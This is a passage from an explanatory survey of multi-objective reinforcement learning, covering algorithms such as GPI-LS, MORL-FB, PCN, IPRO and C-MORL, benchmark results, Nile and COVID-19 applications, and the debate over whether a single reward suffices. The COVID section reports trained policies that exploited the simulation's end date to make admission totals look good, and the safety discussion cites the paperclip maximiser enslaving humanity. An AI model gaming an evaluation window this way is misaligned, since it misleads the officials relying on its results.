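Lucas Alegre and colleagues published GPI-LS in the same year. It combines policies the agent already knows, using *generalised policy improvement*. In each state, the agent estimates the return from taking each action and then following each known policy, and it takes the action with the highest value under the current weights. The combined policy is at least as good as each original when the estimates are accurate, and it can be better if different policies are strong in different states. Envelope does a similar search across weightings to calculate its training targets, while GPI-LS does one whenever the agent acts. GPI-LS also chooses the next weights to train on by their possible gain, as optimistic linear support does. An extension, GPI-PD, learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate experience for training.

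In 2024, Florian Felten, El-Ghazali Talbi and Grégoire Danoy published MORL/D, a simpler approach based on *decomposition*. It splits the problem into several weighted sums, trains a policy on each with a standard algorithm, and lets the policies share their stored experience. One version also adjusts the weights during training to spread the policies along the front.

### A common test bed

For years, researchers tested these methods on their own versions of each problem, often with code that nobody maintained. Felten, Alegre and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their MO-Gymnasium library contains more than 20 environments, including Minecart, Super Mario and several robot tasks. Each has a version number that changes whenever an edit could affect results. A companion library, MORL-Baselines,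 contains more than ten algorithms.

Felten and colleagues' first comparisons used ten training runs for each algorithm and environment and took about three months of computation. On Minecart, GPI-PD was clearly best on every measure. Envelope did worse than a method designed for problems without chance events, even though Minecart has them. On HalfCheetah, the two GPI methods had the highest hypervolume and expected utility, although they trained for at most 200,000 steps and PGMORL trained for 5 million. PGMORL and CAPQL, the algorithm with a bonus for randomness, found more closely spaced policies. PGMORL did better when compared by training time instead of steps, because each of its steps takes little computation, but the GPI methods still won.

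They did not tune every algorithm thoroughly, and they call the results a proof of concept. The comparisons are still useful because all the algorithms shared the same environments and code, and later papers have mostly used the same library.

### Learning without a fixed reward

The 2026 method by Chen and colleagues outperformed PGMORL, PD-MORL, GPI-LS and Envelope on this test bed. It builds on *reward-free* reinforcement learning, in which an agent explores without any reward to prepare for whatever reward function it may receive later. A weighted sum of known objectives is a special case of such a function.

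Their algorithm, MORL-FB, separates where a policy goes from how much those places are worth. A backward network B turns each state into a list of numbers. A forward network F does the same for the future that follows an action. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results estimates how much the agent will later visit that state. Once a reward function R is known, the agent calculates

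z = E[B(s)R(s, a)]

over its stored experience, and the value of an action is F(s, a, z)·z. To serve a user with weights **w**, it uses **w**·**r** as the reward.

The existing reward-free algorithm did badly on multi-objective tasks because it trained on random values of z, most of which had little to do with the actual objectives. Training only on the exact z for each weighting covers too little, because with two objectives all those values lie in a single plane, while z has many more dimensions. Chen and colleagues instead calculate z from small random batches of stored steps. The result is roughly right for the chosen weights but varies from batch to batch, so the agent also practises on related tasks. They also add a training term that uses the observed rewards directly.

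Chen and colleagues tuned every algorithm's settings and trained each one for 3 million steps on six robot tasks with up to five objectives. MORL-FB had the best or nearly the best utility and hypervolume on every task. In direct comparisons across 500 random weightings, it beat each rival more than half the time. PD-MORL did well with two objectives but fell behind with more. The researchers ran it without its pre-trained component for interpolating between preferences because that component needs a lot of extra data, so the full version might have done better.

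MORL-FB's most useful practical advantage may be that it needs few weightings for training. In another test, the agents trained only on equal weights and on weightings that count a single objective, for a total of six weightings with five objectives. PD-MORL became noticeably worse at other weightings, while MORL-FB barely changed. MORL-FB could also handle new objectives without retraining. After learning to control a one-legged robot with two objectives, it performed well when the researchers added jump height and vertical speed. It still explores poorly when rewards are rare.

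### New surroundings

All these tests evaluate the agent in the same environment it trained in. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment after every training run, for example by making the floor slippery or redistributing the robot's weight. They then tested eight algorithms in a range of settings, mostly at the extremes of that range.

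Each setting has its own Pareto front, so they rescaled the objectives to a common range and divided the agent's hypervolume by that of the best known front for the setting. A score of 1 means the agent matched that front. The table gives the highest score in each domain, averaged over the middle half of the results.

| Domain | Best algorithm | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | GPI-LS | 0.66 |
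| Hopper | MORL/D with moving weights | 0.56 |
| Humanoid | MORL/D | 0.41 |
| Grid with lava | MORL/D | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | MORL/D with moving weights | 0.28 |
| Super Mario Bros. | GPI-LS | 0.07 |

These winning scores are low. In the lava grid, an agent trained on a single layout followed the best routes, while one trained on many layouts wandered and collected penalties. In Super Mario, agents scored close to zero on a stage they had not seen, even though it looked like a mixture of their training stages, probably because they had memorised sequences of moves. None of the eight algorithms was designed for changing environments, and they did not include PD-MORL or the later MORL-FB.

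Separate objectives did help on the hopping robot, where several multi-objective agents earned more of the standard single reward than an agent trained on that reward alone. Under their best policies, the robot leaned forward for speed on normal ground and stayed upright on slippery ground, while the single-reward agent used one gait everywhere. However, Teoh and colleagues picked the best multi-objective policy for each setting after seeing the scores. A user in an unfamiliar place would have to try several policies first, and the robot might fall over during some of those trials.

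### Building a front from trained policies

Companies often train a robot for speed and only later decide that they also care about energy. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, build a set of compromises from policies that have each trained on one objective. Their method, MAPEX, needs those policies, their stored experience and their critics, the networks that predict future reward. It then repeats these steps:

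1. It measures the return vectors of the current policies and picks a gap between two neighbours, favouring wide gaps.
2. It takes the midpoint of the gap as its target and turns the direction of that point into weights. Between (9, 1) and (1, 9), the midpoint is (5, 5), so the weights are equal.
3. It mixes the stored experience of the original policies in proportion to the weights.
4. For each stored action, the critics estimate the *advantage* on every objective, meaning how much better the action is than the new policy's own choice. MAPEX combines these figures using the weights.
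5. It trains the new policy to imitate the stored actions, giving far more influence to those with a high combined advantage.

With equal weights, an action that gains 2 on speed and loses 1 on energy has a positive combined advantage, so the new policy copies it more strongly than an average action.

On the hopping robot, MAPEX needed about 100 new samples to reach a hypervolume that took an earlier method, MOPDERL, about 100,000 from the same starting policies. That is 0.1% of the samples, not the 0.001% in the paper's abstract. MAPEX's count probably leaves out the test runs in the first step, since it evaluates each policy over five runs of up to 750 steps.

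MAPEX is less attractive if the single-objective policies do not exist yet. When every method had the same total training budget, MORL/D had a higher hypervolume on four of five robots, and on the two-legged walker its hypervolume was more than twice MAPEX's. Thakar and colleagues call their fronts competitive, which overstates the result for that robot. MAPEX also can't discover behaviour missing from the stored experience. For example, if one policy walks and the other crawls, there may be no good gait in between.

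### Learning from fixed data

*Offline* methods learn only from recorded data, which is useful when experiments are slow or dangerous. The standard collection of such data for several objectives is D4MORL, which Baiting Zhu and colleagues released in 2023. It contains 1.8 million recorded runs from six simulated robot tasks, each with two or three objectives. Every task has an expert dataset and a noisier amateur one.

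Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained the Foundation Pareto Flow Policy (FP2) on this collection. It is a generative model, like those that produce images, but it outputs a short sequence of states and actions. During training, the model mixes a real sequence x with random noise z₀ to get tx + (1 − t)z₀, where t is between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real sequence, x − z₀. To act, it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions until it has a usable plan. The user can guide this process with weights or a phrase such as "run economically".

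FP2 trains in three stages, modelled on those of large language models. It first learns from 70% of the data, including many poor runs. It then trains further on the best runs in that data, those on the first two non-dominated fronts. Finally, it can adapt to new weights or a new robot with 1,000 small updates. An extra term in the error keeps the behaviours for neighbouring weights similar but distinct, because noisy data can blur them together.

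The researchers removed 30% of the preferences from the data and compared FP2 with MODULI, the previous best offline method. On the expert data, FP2 had a higher hypervolume in 11 of 12 tests and better sparsity in 10. Across all 36 comparisons, expert and amateur, the median improvement was 1% for hypervolume and 29% for sparsity. FP2 therefore fills in the front more evenly without extending it much, as expected from a model that imitates recorded runs.

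FP2 also adapts quickly. On the missing preferences for HalfCheetah, it reached a hypervolume of 5.69 million with no updates and 5.73 million after 1,000, while a new model reached 4.00 million after 1,000 updates. For the hopping robot, the updates slightly lowered FP2's hypervolume, from 19.5 million to 18.9 million. In a harder test, FP2 trained on five tasks and adapted to a sixth, where it did better than both a new model and MODULI with the same number of updates.

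The staged training seems to matter more than the type of model, because an ordinary diffusion model trained in the same stages did about as well. The phrases add little because the researchers generated them from the weights with fixed templates. They acknowledge that the success on new robots may come from general knowledge of movement rather than anything FP2 learned about trade-offs.

### The compromises these networks miss

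Many of these papers describe their goal as finding the Pareto front, but Envelope, PGMORL, PD-MORL, GPI-LS, MORL/D and MORL-FB all train on weighted sums. With deterministic policies, they can reliably recover at most a convex coverage set, which leaves out compromises such as the transport plan Q. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan acknowledge this limit in the Envelope paper.

Methods based on weighted sums cannot find solutions in concave parts of the Pareto front, but some standard tests don't reveal this limitation. The Envelope experiments used a version of Deep Sea Treasure with the concave parts of the front removed, and a fruit tree task in which every outcome is best for some weighting. Felten and colleagues report that GPI-LS, which also uses weighted sums, found the true front of Deep Sea Treasure. It could do so only if that front had no concave parts.

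Chen and colleagues defend weighted sums by citing Lu, Herman and Yu's proof that such sums can reach the whole Pareto front, but that proof applies only if the agent may choose actions at random.

A few of the methods could find a policy in a dent by luck. Hu and Luo keep every policy that no other dominates, including those reached partway through training, though their weighted gradients do not steer training toward dents. FP2 imitates recorded runs, so it could copy such a policy if the data contained one. The user would still have to request the policy by giving weights, and no weights specify a plan like Q.

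## Neural methods for the whole Pareto front, from 2019

No weighted sum selects the transport plan Q, but a user can still request it another way, for example by asking for at least 4 for each district. Since 2019, researchers have developed neural methods that accept several kinds of requests like this.

### Shortfall from an ideal point

An older idea, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, ranks policies by how far they fall short of an *ideal point* **z**, which combines the best available value on each objective. It multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest result:

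maxᵢ wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ(π))

The policy with the lowest score is best. For the transport plans, the ideal point is (9, 9). With a weight of 0.5 on each district, P and R each score 4, because each leaves one district 8 short of the ideal. Q leaves both districts 5 short and scores 2.5, so it is best. It remains best at any weight for District 1 between about 0.385 and 0.615.

*Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, 2013) proposed this function for reinforcement learning. The largest shortfall over a whole run is not the sum of the shortfalls at each step, so the ordinary Bellman equation does not apply. The Chebyshev learner in the Deep Sea Treasure comparison therefore had no guarantee of finding the best policy for its weights. Researchers still use the function. For example, *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*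 (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines it with an actor-critic method.

Pareto-DQN, which Reymond and Nowé published in 2019, is a neural version of Pareto Q-learning that tries to approximate the front directly, without a utility function. *gTLO* (2022) still described it as the only published method known to search for a whole set of policies in one learning process without assuming weighted sums.

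### Requesting a return vector

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) introduces a network, PCN, that takes as input the current state, the return vector the user wants from that point on, and the *horizon*, the number of steps left to achieve it. For each action, PCN outputs a confidence that the action leads to that return in that time.

PCN learns by imitating its own past runs. Even a mediocre run is a correct demonstration of how to get the return it got. Suppose a bus run lasts three steps and earns (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2), for a total of (4, 4). The agent stores three examples, each with the state at the time:

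| Steps left | Return still to come | Action to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (4, 4) | The first |
| 2 | (3, 4) | The second |
| 1 | (3, 2) | The third |

Training then goes as follows:

1. The agent acts at random for a few runs and stores them in this form.
2. It trains the network to predict the stored action from the state, horizon and return, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label.
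3. It picks one of the non-dominated returns in its store at random and raises the target for one objective. The increase is a random amount, at most the standard deviation of that objective among the non-dominated returns.
4. It runs the network with the new target. After each step, it subtracts the reward received from the target and 1 from the horizon.
5. It stores the new runs with the returns they actually earned, deletes the least useful runs, and repeats from step 2.

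If the best returns so far are those of P, Q and R, District 1's values are 9, 4 and 1, with a standard deviation of about 3.3. Starting from Q, the agent might request any return from (4, 4) to (7.3, 4). An impossible request does little harm, because the agent stores the run under its actual return. The method relies on the network to generalise, so that requesting a return slightly beyond those in its training data produces slightly better actions.

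When the agent deletes runs, it tends to keep those whose returns are on or near the current front, and it penalises returns with close neighbours. Otherwise the store could fill up with near copies of a few policies, and the network would forget the others.

At its best, PCN recovered all ten policies in Deep Sea Treasure. The Radial Algorithm, which trains separate policies with different weights on their gradients, found only the two extremes, yet its hypervolume was 98% of PCN's. The *ε-indicator* shows the difference better. It is the largest gap, on any objective, between a policy on the true front and the closest policy in the set. It averaged 0.04 for PCN and 0.67 for the Radial Algorithm.

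Reymond and colleagues built a grid problem with two to nine objectives. The Radial Algorithm became too slow with more than five objectives. A method that evolves a distribution of policies matched or beat the ε-indicator of Pareto Conditioned Networks (PCN) with up to four objectives but did significantly worse with more. Lorenz Conditioned Networks later adapted PCN to fairness between groups.

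### Why chance misleads PCN

PCN assumes that repeating the actions of a past run will produce the same return. It stores the returns of single runs, not averages, so it can't tell a good decision from a lucky one. Suppose one road gives the districts (10, 10) one day in ten and (0, 0) otherwise, while another always gives (4, 4). The first road is worth (1, 1) on average, but after one lucky run the agent has a stored return of (10, 10), which dominates every other stored return. A user who requests (10, 10) will get (0, 0) nine times out of ten, and the agent may delete the runs worth (4, 4) because they look inferior.

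Reymond, Hayes and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem in *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning*. They add a little noise to the stored returns during training, which makes the network less likely to memorise exact outcomes. Chance also has only a small effect on each week in their epidemic model, so the agent can compensate for a bad week later. Neither the added noise nor the small weekly effects would help with the road that usually gives nothing.

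### Ruling out regions of the front

*Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation*, or IPRO, is the method that Röpke and colleagues developed for problems with chance events and policies with memory. It solves a sequence of single-objective problems. In each, a solver must find a policy that beats a given *reference point* **r** on every objective, or report that none exists. One way to set this up is as a constrained problem, in which the solver maximises the sum of the objectives while keeping each one above its reference value. In their experiments, Röpke and colleagues instead maximise a variant of the Chebyshev function:

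minᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ λᵢ(Vᵢ − rᵢ)

This function measures gains above a reference point instead of shortfalls from an ideal. Each λᵢ divides an objective by its range to put the objectives on a common scale. The second term, with a small ρ, breaks ties. Without it, (1, 2) and (1, 1) could have the same score. If ρ is too large, the function behaves like a weighted sum and may select a policy that does not beat the reference point.

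Suppose the transport authority rules out coin tosses and must choose one of its four plans. IPRO would proceed like this:

1. The planner finds the best and worst values for each district separately. This gives it P and R, an ideal point of (9, 9) and a lower corner of (1, 1). Every plan on the front lies in the square between these two points. As far as the planner knows, a plan worth (9, 9) might exist, which would give one district 8 more than P or R does.
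2. It uses (1, 1) as the reference point. P and R do not qualify, because each gives one district exactly 1. Q is 3 above the reference point for both districts and S is 2 above it, so the solver returns Q.
3. The planner rules out everything between (1, 1) and (4, 4), because Q dominates it. It also rules out everything better than Q for both districts, because the solver would have returned such a plan instead.
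4. Two rectangles remain. In one, District 1 gets between 1 and 4 and District 2 between 4 and 9. In the other, the districts are reversed.

The best plan the first rectangle could contain is (4, 9), which is 3 better than R for District 1 and no better for District 2. The second rectangle is a mirror image, so after one query the authority could be missing at most 3, down from 8. The planner next tries the reference points (1, 4) and (4, 1), finds no plan for either, and closes both rectangles. This proves that P, Q and R are the only points on the front.

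The authority can stop at any stage and still know the largest possible loss. Optimistic linear support gives a similar bound, but only for users whose preferences are weighted sums of the objectives.

IPRO's guarantee depends on a solver that never makes mistakes. Efficient solvers exist for small, fully known problems when the agent may act at random. For deterministic policies with memory, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. Röpke and colleagues therefore use three standard neural algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, and add the accrued reward to the state. If one of these fails to find a policy that exists, IPRO wrongly closes the region containing it. IPRO can reopen the region if a later result reveals the mistake, but nothing ensures that such a result will appear. The DQN version also uses the current run's accrued reward where the criterion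 requires an average over runs, a mismatch related to the one behind the Q-learner's error in Space Traders.

The table gives the ε-indicator averaged over five training runs, where lower values are better. Röpke and colleagues estimated the true front by combining the results of all the algorithms.

| Method | Deep Sea Treasure, 2 objectives | Minecart, 3 objectives | Robot arm, 4 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
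| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.50 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

This version of Deep Sea Treasure keeps the concave parts of its front, so GPI-LS and Envelope, which use weighted sums, miss policies there. They do best on Minecart, whose designers gave it a front with no concave parts. IPRO with A2C is the most consistent, and a user can apply it without knowing the front's shape. But it is slow because it learns one policy per query, while PCN learns many at once. On Minecart, IPRO's results were still improving after millions of steps.

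IPRO may need many more queries as the number of objectives grows. If the range of each of d objectives is k times the error the user will tolerate, it may need up to kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ queries. With k = 8, that is 15 queries for two objectives, 169 for three and 144,495 for six. These are worst cases, but each query can require training a policy, and the experiments used at most four objectives.

### Filling gaps with constraints

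C-MORL, from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, also uses constraints but scales better. It first trains a few policies, such as six, on different weighted sums. It then picks the policies with the widest gaps around them and extends each one in every direction. To extend a policy π towards objective l, it looks for a new policy π′ that solves

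maximise V_l(π′) subject to Vᵢ(π′) ≥ βVᵢ(π) for every other objective i

With β = 0.9, the new policy may lose at most a tenth of the previous policy's value on each of the other objectives. If the authority accepts random choices and C-MORL starts from P (9, 1), a step to help District 2 must keep District 1 at 8.1 or more. The best result is a mixture of P and R worth (8.1, 1.9). The next step leads to about (7.3, 2.7), and so on along the front. With deterministic plans, a constraint can also select a plan in a dent, such as Q, which is the best of the four plans for District 2 among those that give District 1 at least 4.

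C-MORL enforces the limits with a penalty that grows steeply as a policy approaches one of them. Liu and colleagues prove that suitable limits always lead to a policy on the front, but their condition for suitable limits is too strict and too slow to check in practice. The simpler rule with β lacks this guarantee.

C-MORL's running time grows in proportion to the number of objectives. In a building-heating task with nine objectives, PGMORL, GPI-LS and MORL/D exceeded the 100-hour limit, while C-MORL finished with the highest hypervolume. Across ten benchmarks, it had the highest average hypervolume on all ten, leading the best rival by 0.3% to 18%, and the highest expected utility on nine.

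However, C-MORL still needs weights from users, and it returns the stored policy with the highest weighted sum. It would therefore never return Q, even if the search had found that policy. The authority would have to look through the stored policies itself to find Q.

CAPQL, the algorithm with a bonus for randomness, takes weights as input and reaches compromises by acting at random, without stored policies or constraints. For the transport authority, it would approximate a mixture of P and R and could not commit to Q. Lu, Herman and Yu tested it only for users whose weights are within 22.5 degrees of equal weighting, which with two objectives means weights between about 0.29 and 0.71.

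### One network with a smoother preference

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, return to the Chebyshev function and smooth it:

u(**V**, **w**) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ)

As τ approaches zero, this becomes minus the largest weighted shortfall. With a larger τ, the smaller shortfalls count too, so the function has no sharp corners.

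Kubo and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions where the agent may act at random, each set of positive weights has exactly one best value vector. This vector is always on the front and changes gradually with the weights. They also prove that every point on the front is best for some weights. For the transport authority, if τ is close to zero, the best policy chooses P with a probability equal to District 1's weight and otherwise chooses R. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the expected benefits from (5, 5) to (5.8, 4.2), with no sudden switch to P.

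To find the policy for given weights, the agent calculates how much a small gain on each objective would currently raise u, and uses these values as temporary weights. It improves its policy for the resulting weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy, and then recalculates the temporary weights. After k rounds, the error in u is at most a constant divided by k. The penalty disappears once the policy stops changing, whereas CAPQL's bonus changes the goal permanently, which is why its policies fall short of the front.

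The neural version takes the weights as an input, so one network serves every user. Kubo and colleagues ranked it against five other methods on eight tasks with a fixed list of actions. Its average rank for hypervolume was 1.75, compared with 4.12 for both CAPQL and C-MORL. It also had the best average rank for expected utility, 3.12, but the differences were within the margin of error. C-MORL had the best sparsity. Ranks do not show how large the differences were. The proofs do not cover neural networks. Kubo and colleagues tested only a simplified version on robots with continuous movements, because the full update is hard to keep stable.

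The method's guarantees depend on the authority accepting random choices. An authority that does not allow them would need a method such as PCN or IPRO to find Q.

### Four dams on the Nile

Water managers and health officials are obvious users of a Pareto front, but the two studies below are simulations, and neither reports that officials used the results to choose a policy.

Hayes and colleagues describe a single reservoir whose average inflow is too low to meet demand. Its operator must store water for later, but a fuller reservoir is more likely to flood the land upstream. Researchers first approached such problems with weighted sums of the objectives. *Nested algorithms for optimal reservoir operation* (2016) describes a method by Castelletti and colleagues that learns operating policies for all weightings in one training process.

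*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models the competing interests of Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia in the Nile. Each month for 20 years, the agent decides how much water to release from four dams, including the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam and Egypt's High Aswan Dam. The four objectives are to reduce irrigation shortages in Egypt, reduce them in Sudan, keep the High Aswan reservoir high enough to generate power, and produce electricity in Ethiopia.

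They compared three general-purpose algorithms with EMODPS, a specialised method from water management that evolves a population of release rules. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Hypervolume, as a share of EMODPS | Policies found |
|---|---|---|
| EMODPS | 100% | 327 |
| GPI-LS | 68% | 41 |
| PCN | 10% | 51 |
| CAPQL | 1% | 9 |

GPI-LS can't find policies in concave parts of the Pareto front, but its hypervolume was still more than six times PCN's. PCN and CAPQL found policies in only a narrow part of the range, so poor exploration hurt their results more than the shape of the front hurt those of GPI-LS. Different training runs of PCN and GPI-LS also seem to have found different regions, since the sets combined across runs were larger than the average set from a single run.

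The comparison may favour EMODPS. The learning algorithms each had 200,000 monthly decisions, while EMODPS had 20,000 evaluations. If each evaluation simulates the full 20 years, EMODPS had 4.8 million decisions, 24 times as many. Osika and colleagues chose both budgets based on when progress levelled off, so more training might not have brought the learning algorithms level with EMODPS. The study mainly tests algorithms and provides little information about which compromises are open to Egypt, Sudan and Ethiopia.

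### Leaving lockdown in Belgium

The COVID-19 study by Reymond, Hayes and colleagues uses a model of the Belgian epidemic with ten age groups, which epidemiologists had built to study ways out of the first lockdown. A PCN agent decides each week what share of normal contacts to allow at work, at school and in leisure time, from the end of that lockdown on 4 May 2020 until the end of August. The two objectives are to minimise hospital admissions and to minimise the number of social contacts people lose, a rough measure of the burden on society. In a second version, infections replace admissions.

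The resulting front ranges from policies with almost no restrictions to very strict ones. The PCN policies dominated nearly all of 100 fixed policies that keep restrictions at one level throughout, most clearly among the compromises. Some PCN policies had over 20,000 fewer hospital admissions for the same number of lost contacts. They achieved this by lifting restrictions gradually over the summer, at a pace that kept admissions level before they declined.

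The strictest policy began to reopen work and leisure at the end of July, because the epidemic had mostly died out by then and further restrictions would have achieved little. When the only goal was to minimise hospital admissions, each person lost more than a thousand social contacts over four months.

PCN handled chance events fairly well here. With each objective's range scaled to 1, policies missed their requested returns by 0.007 on average in a deterministic version of the model and by 0.024 in a stochastic one. The larger error corresponds to about 3,600 more hospital admissions than requested.

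The study also found a fault that the value vectors did not show. Some policies trained on hospital admissions lifted restrictions before the epidemic was over. Infections rose again in late summer, but the simulation ended before most of the resulting admissions, so the totals looked good. Other policies had similar totals without a new wave. An official could not have distinguished the two kinds using only the totals for admissions and lost contacts, but a graph of infections over time would have shown the difference.

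## The dispute from 2021 over whether a single reward number is enough

Some researchers doubt that an agent ever needs more than one reward. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward number. If this *reward hypothesis* is right, a dam operator can always combine power, irrigation and flood risk into one number, and a vector reward may be convenient but is never necessary.

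### Reward is enough

Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind later made a bolder claim in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. In their example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must learn to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead others who might steal them. They argue that even a reward of 1 for each round pebble could, in a rich enough world, lead an agent to study the tides, invent tools and found a pebble-collecting company. As evidence they point to AlphaZero, which discovered new openings and strategies in Go when rewarded only for the result of each game.

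This claim is separate from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. Silver and colleagues are interested in the abilities an agent develops while pursuing any one goal.

In "Reward is Enough", Silver and colleagues discuss multiple goals only briefly. They say one number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

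### The reply from multi-objective researchers

Vamplew, Smith and ten colleagues, including Hayes and Rădulescu, replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They accept that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation. But they point out that weighted sums miss compromises in concave parts of the Pareto front, such as the transport plan Q, and that a single number can't represent strict priorities. They also reverse the argument about special cases by noting that a single reward is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors can handle single rewards too.

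They also argue that an agent with a vector reward adapts faster to new goals because it can learn about objectives that currently have zero weight. Networks that take the weights as an input do this. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to learn from all its observations, so a cart rewarded only for ore could still keep track of its fuel, but it would have to discover for itself that fuel might matter later.

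Vamplew and colleagues also cite evidence from animals. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal pursues food, water, warmth and company, and its brain has no single signal that combines them. Dopamine, the obvious candidate for such a signal, seems to track the difference between expected and actual reward. One brain region compares different goods, but the value it gives to food rises with hunger, so food's value relative to other goods keeps changing.

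Changes in an animal's trade-offs between objectives are weak evidence against a single reward. Silver and colleagues count an animal's body as part of its environment, so hunger is part of the state, and an ordinary reward function can give a higher reward for food when the animal is hungry.

On safety, Vamplew and colleagues compare the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They recommend making safety and ethics separate objectives. This helps only with harms someone has thought to include. An agent with separate rewards for pebbles and paperclips, but none for safety, would be no safer than one with a single reward.

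The two sides are partly answering different questions. One is the mathematical question of whether a single number can express a preference that someone has already settled. The others are the practical questions of whether anyone can write that number down before training and whether other people can inspect the trade-offs inside it.

### The axioms behind a single reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. They start from four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s:

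- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: mixing A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a coin toss for a banana or chocolate.
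- *Continuity*: if A is best, C is worst and B is in between, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility. This function gives each history a single number. To turn that number into rewards, the designer can reward the agent after each step by the change in u, as Kim and colleagues do for ESR. However, this reward may depend on the whole history, which can be too long for the agent to store.

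Practical algorithms usually need a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. To obtain one, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step t before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. If histories A and B have utilities of 10 and 4 and γ(t) is 0.9, putting t first must reduce the gap between them from 6 to 5.4.

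They prove that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount factor γ give

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The discount factor may vary from step to step, so the theorem covers tasks that end as well as tasks that go on forever. It also applies in reverse. A designer who trains an agent on a Markov reward has accepted all five axioms, perhaps without knowing it.

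### Single runs need memory

The delivery firm's goal of maximising the smaller of its two clients' totals violates the time axiom. A single delivery has a utility of 0 whichever client gets it, but after a delivery to client A, serving B raises the utility to 1 while serving A again leaves it at 0. The difference in utility between serving B and serving A is therefore 0 at first and 1 after the delivery to A, and multiplying 0 by a discount factor cannot give 1.

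Under ESR, the firm maximises expected utility, so it still satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A single reward number is then enough if the agent's state includes the reward accrued so far.

The same distinction applies to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider someone who prefers a certain return of 5 to a coin toss between 11 and 0, which averages 5.5. The usual way to express this preference is to apply a curve, such as a logarithm, to the return. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce such a curve for every possible history. Silver and colleagues' remark that one number can represent attitudes to risk can still be true, because their definition allows the environment that produces the reward to depend on the whole history.

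### Averages can break independence

Memory does not solve the problem for SER with a non-linear utility function. Suppose the transport authority scores each plan by the expected benefit to the worse-off district. It is indifferent between P (9, 1) and R (1, 9), which both score 1. If a coin flip between each plan and R then replaces that plan, R with R still scores 1, but P with R gives expected benefits of (5, 5) and scores 5. The authority now prefers the mix of P and R, although independence requires it to stay indifferent.

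No reward for individual runs can express this preference, however much the agent remembers. Every run of the coin toss ends in P or R. If those two outcomes have equal utility, the coin toss has the same average utility as either plan alone, yet the authority strictly prefers the coin toss.

Limits on averages cause similar problems. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives an example in which an agent chooses L or R twice and receives two rewards:

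| Choices | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| L, then L | 1 | −1 |
| L, then R | 0 | −1 |
| R, then L | 1 | −1 |
| R, then R | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the average first reward while keeping the average second reward at 0 or above. Option A is an even chance of RL or RR, which averages (0.5, 0), and option B is LL, which gives (1, −1). A is better because B breaks the limit. Replacing each option with RR half the time changes A's average to (0.25, 0.5) and B's to (0.5, 0). Both now meet the limit and B has the higher first reward, so the preference reverses, which violates independence.

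For continuity, keep the same A, let B be an even chance of LR or RR, which averages (0, 0), and let C be LL. A is best and C is worst, because only C breaks the limit. Any gamble between A and C that includes some chance of C also breaks the limit, so it is worse than B. With no chance of C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. There is no point at which the two are equal. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as C, which must be a slip, because RR meets the limit.)

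Violating independence may be rational here because RR's surplus on the second reward offsets LL's deficit. A power company with an annual emissions cap reasons the same way when it runs a dirty plant only because its other plants are clean. The axiom is more convincing when each run must meet the requirement by itself.

### Ranking every policy or finding the best one

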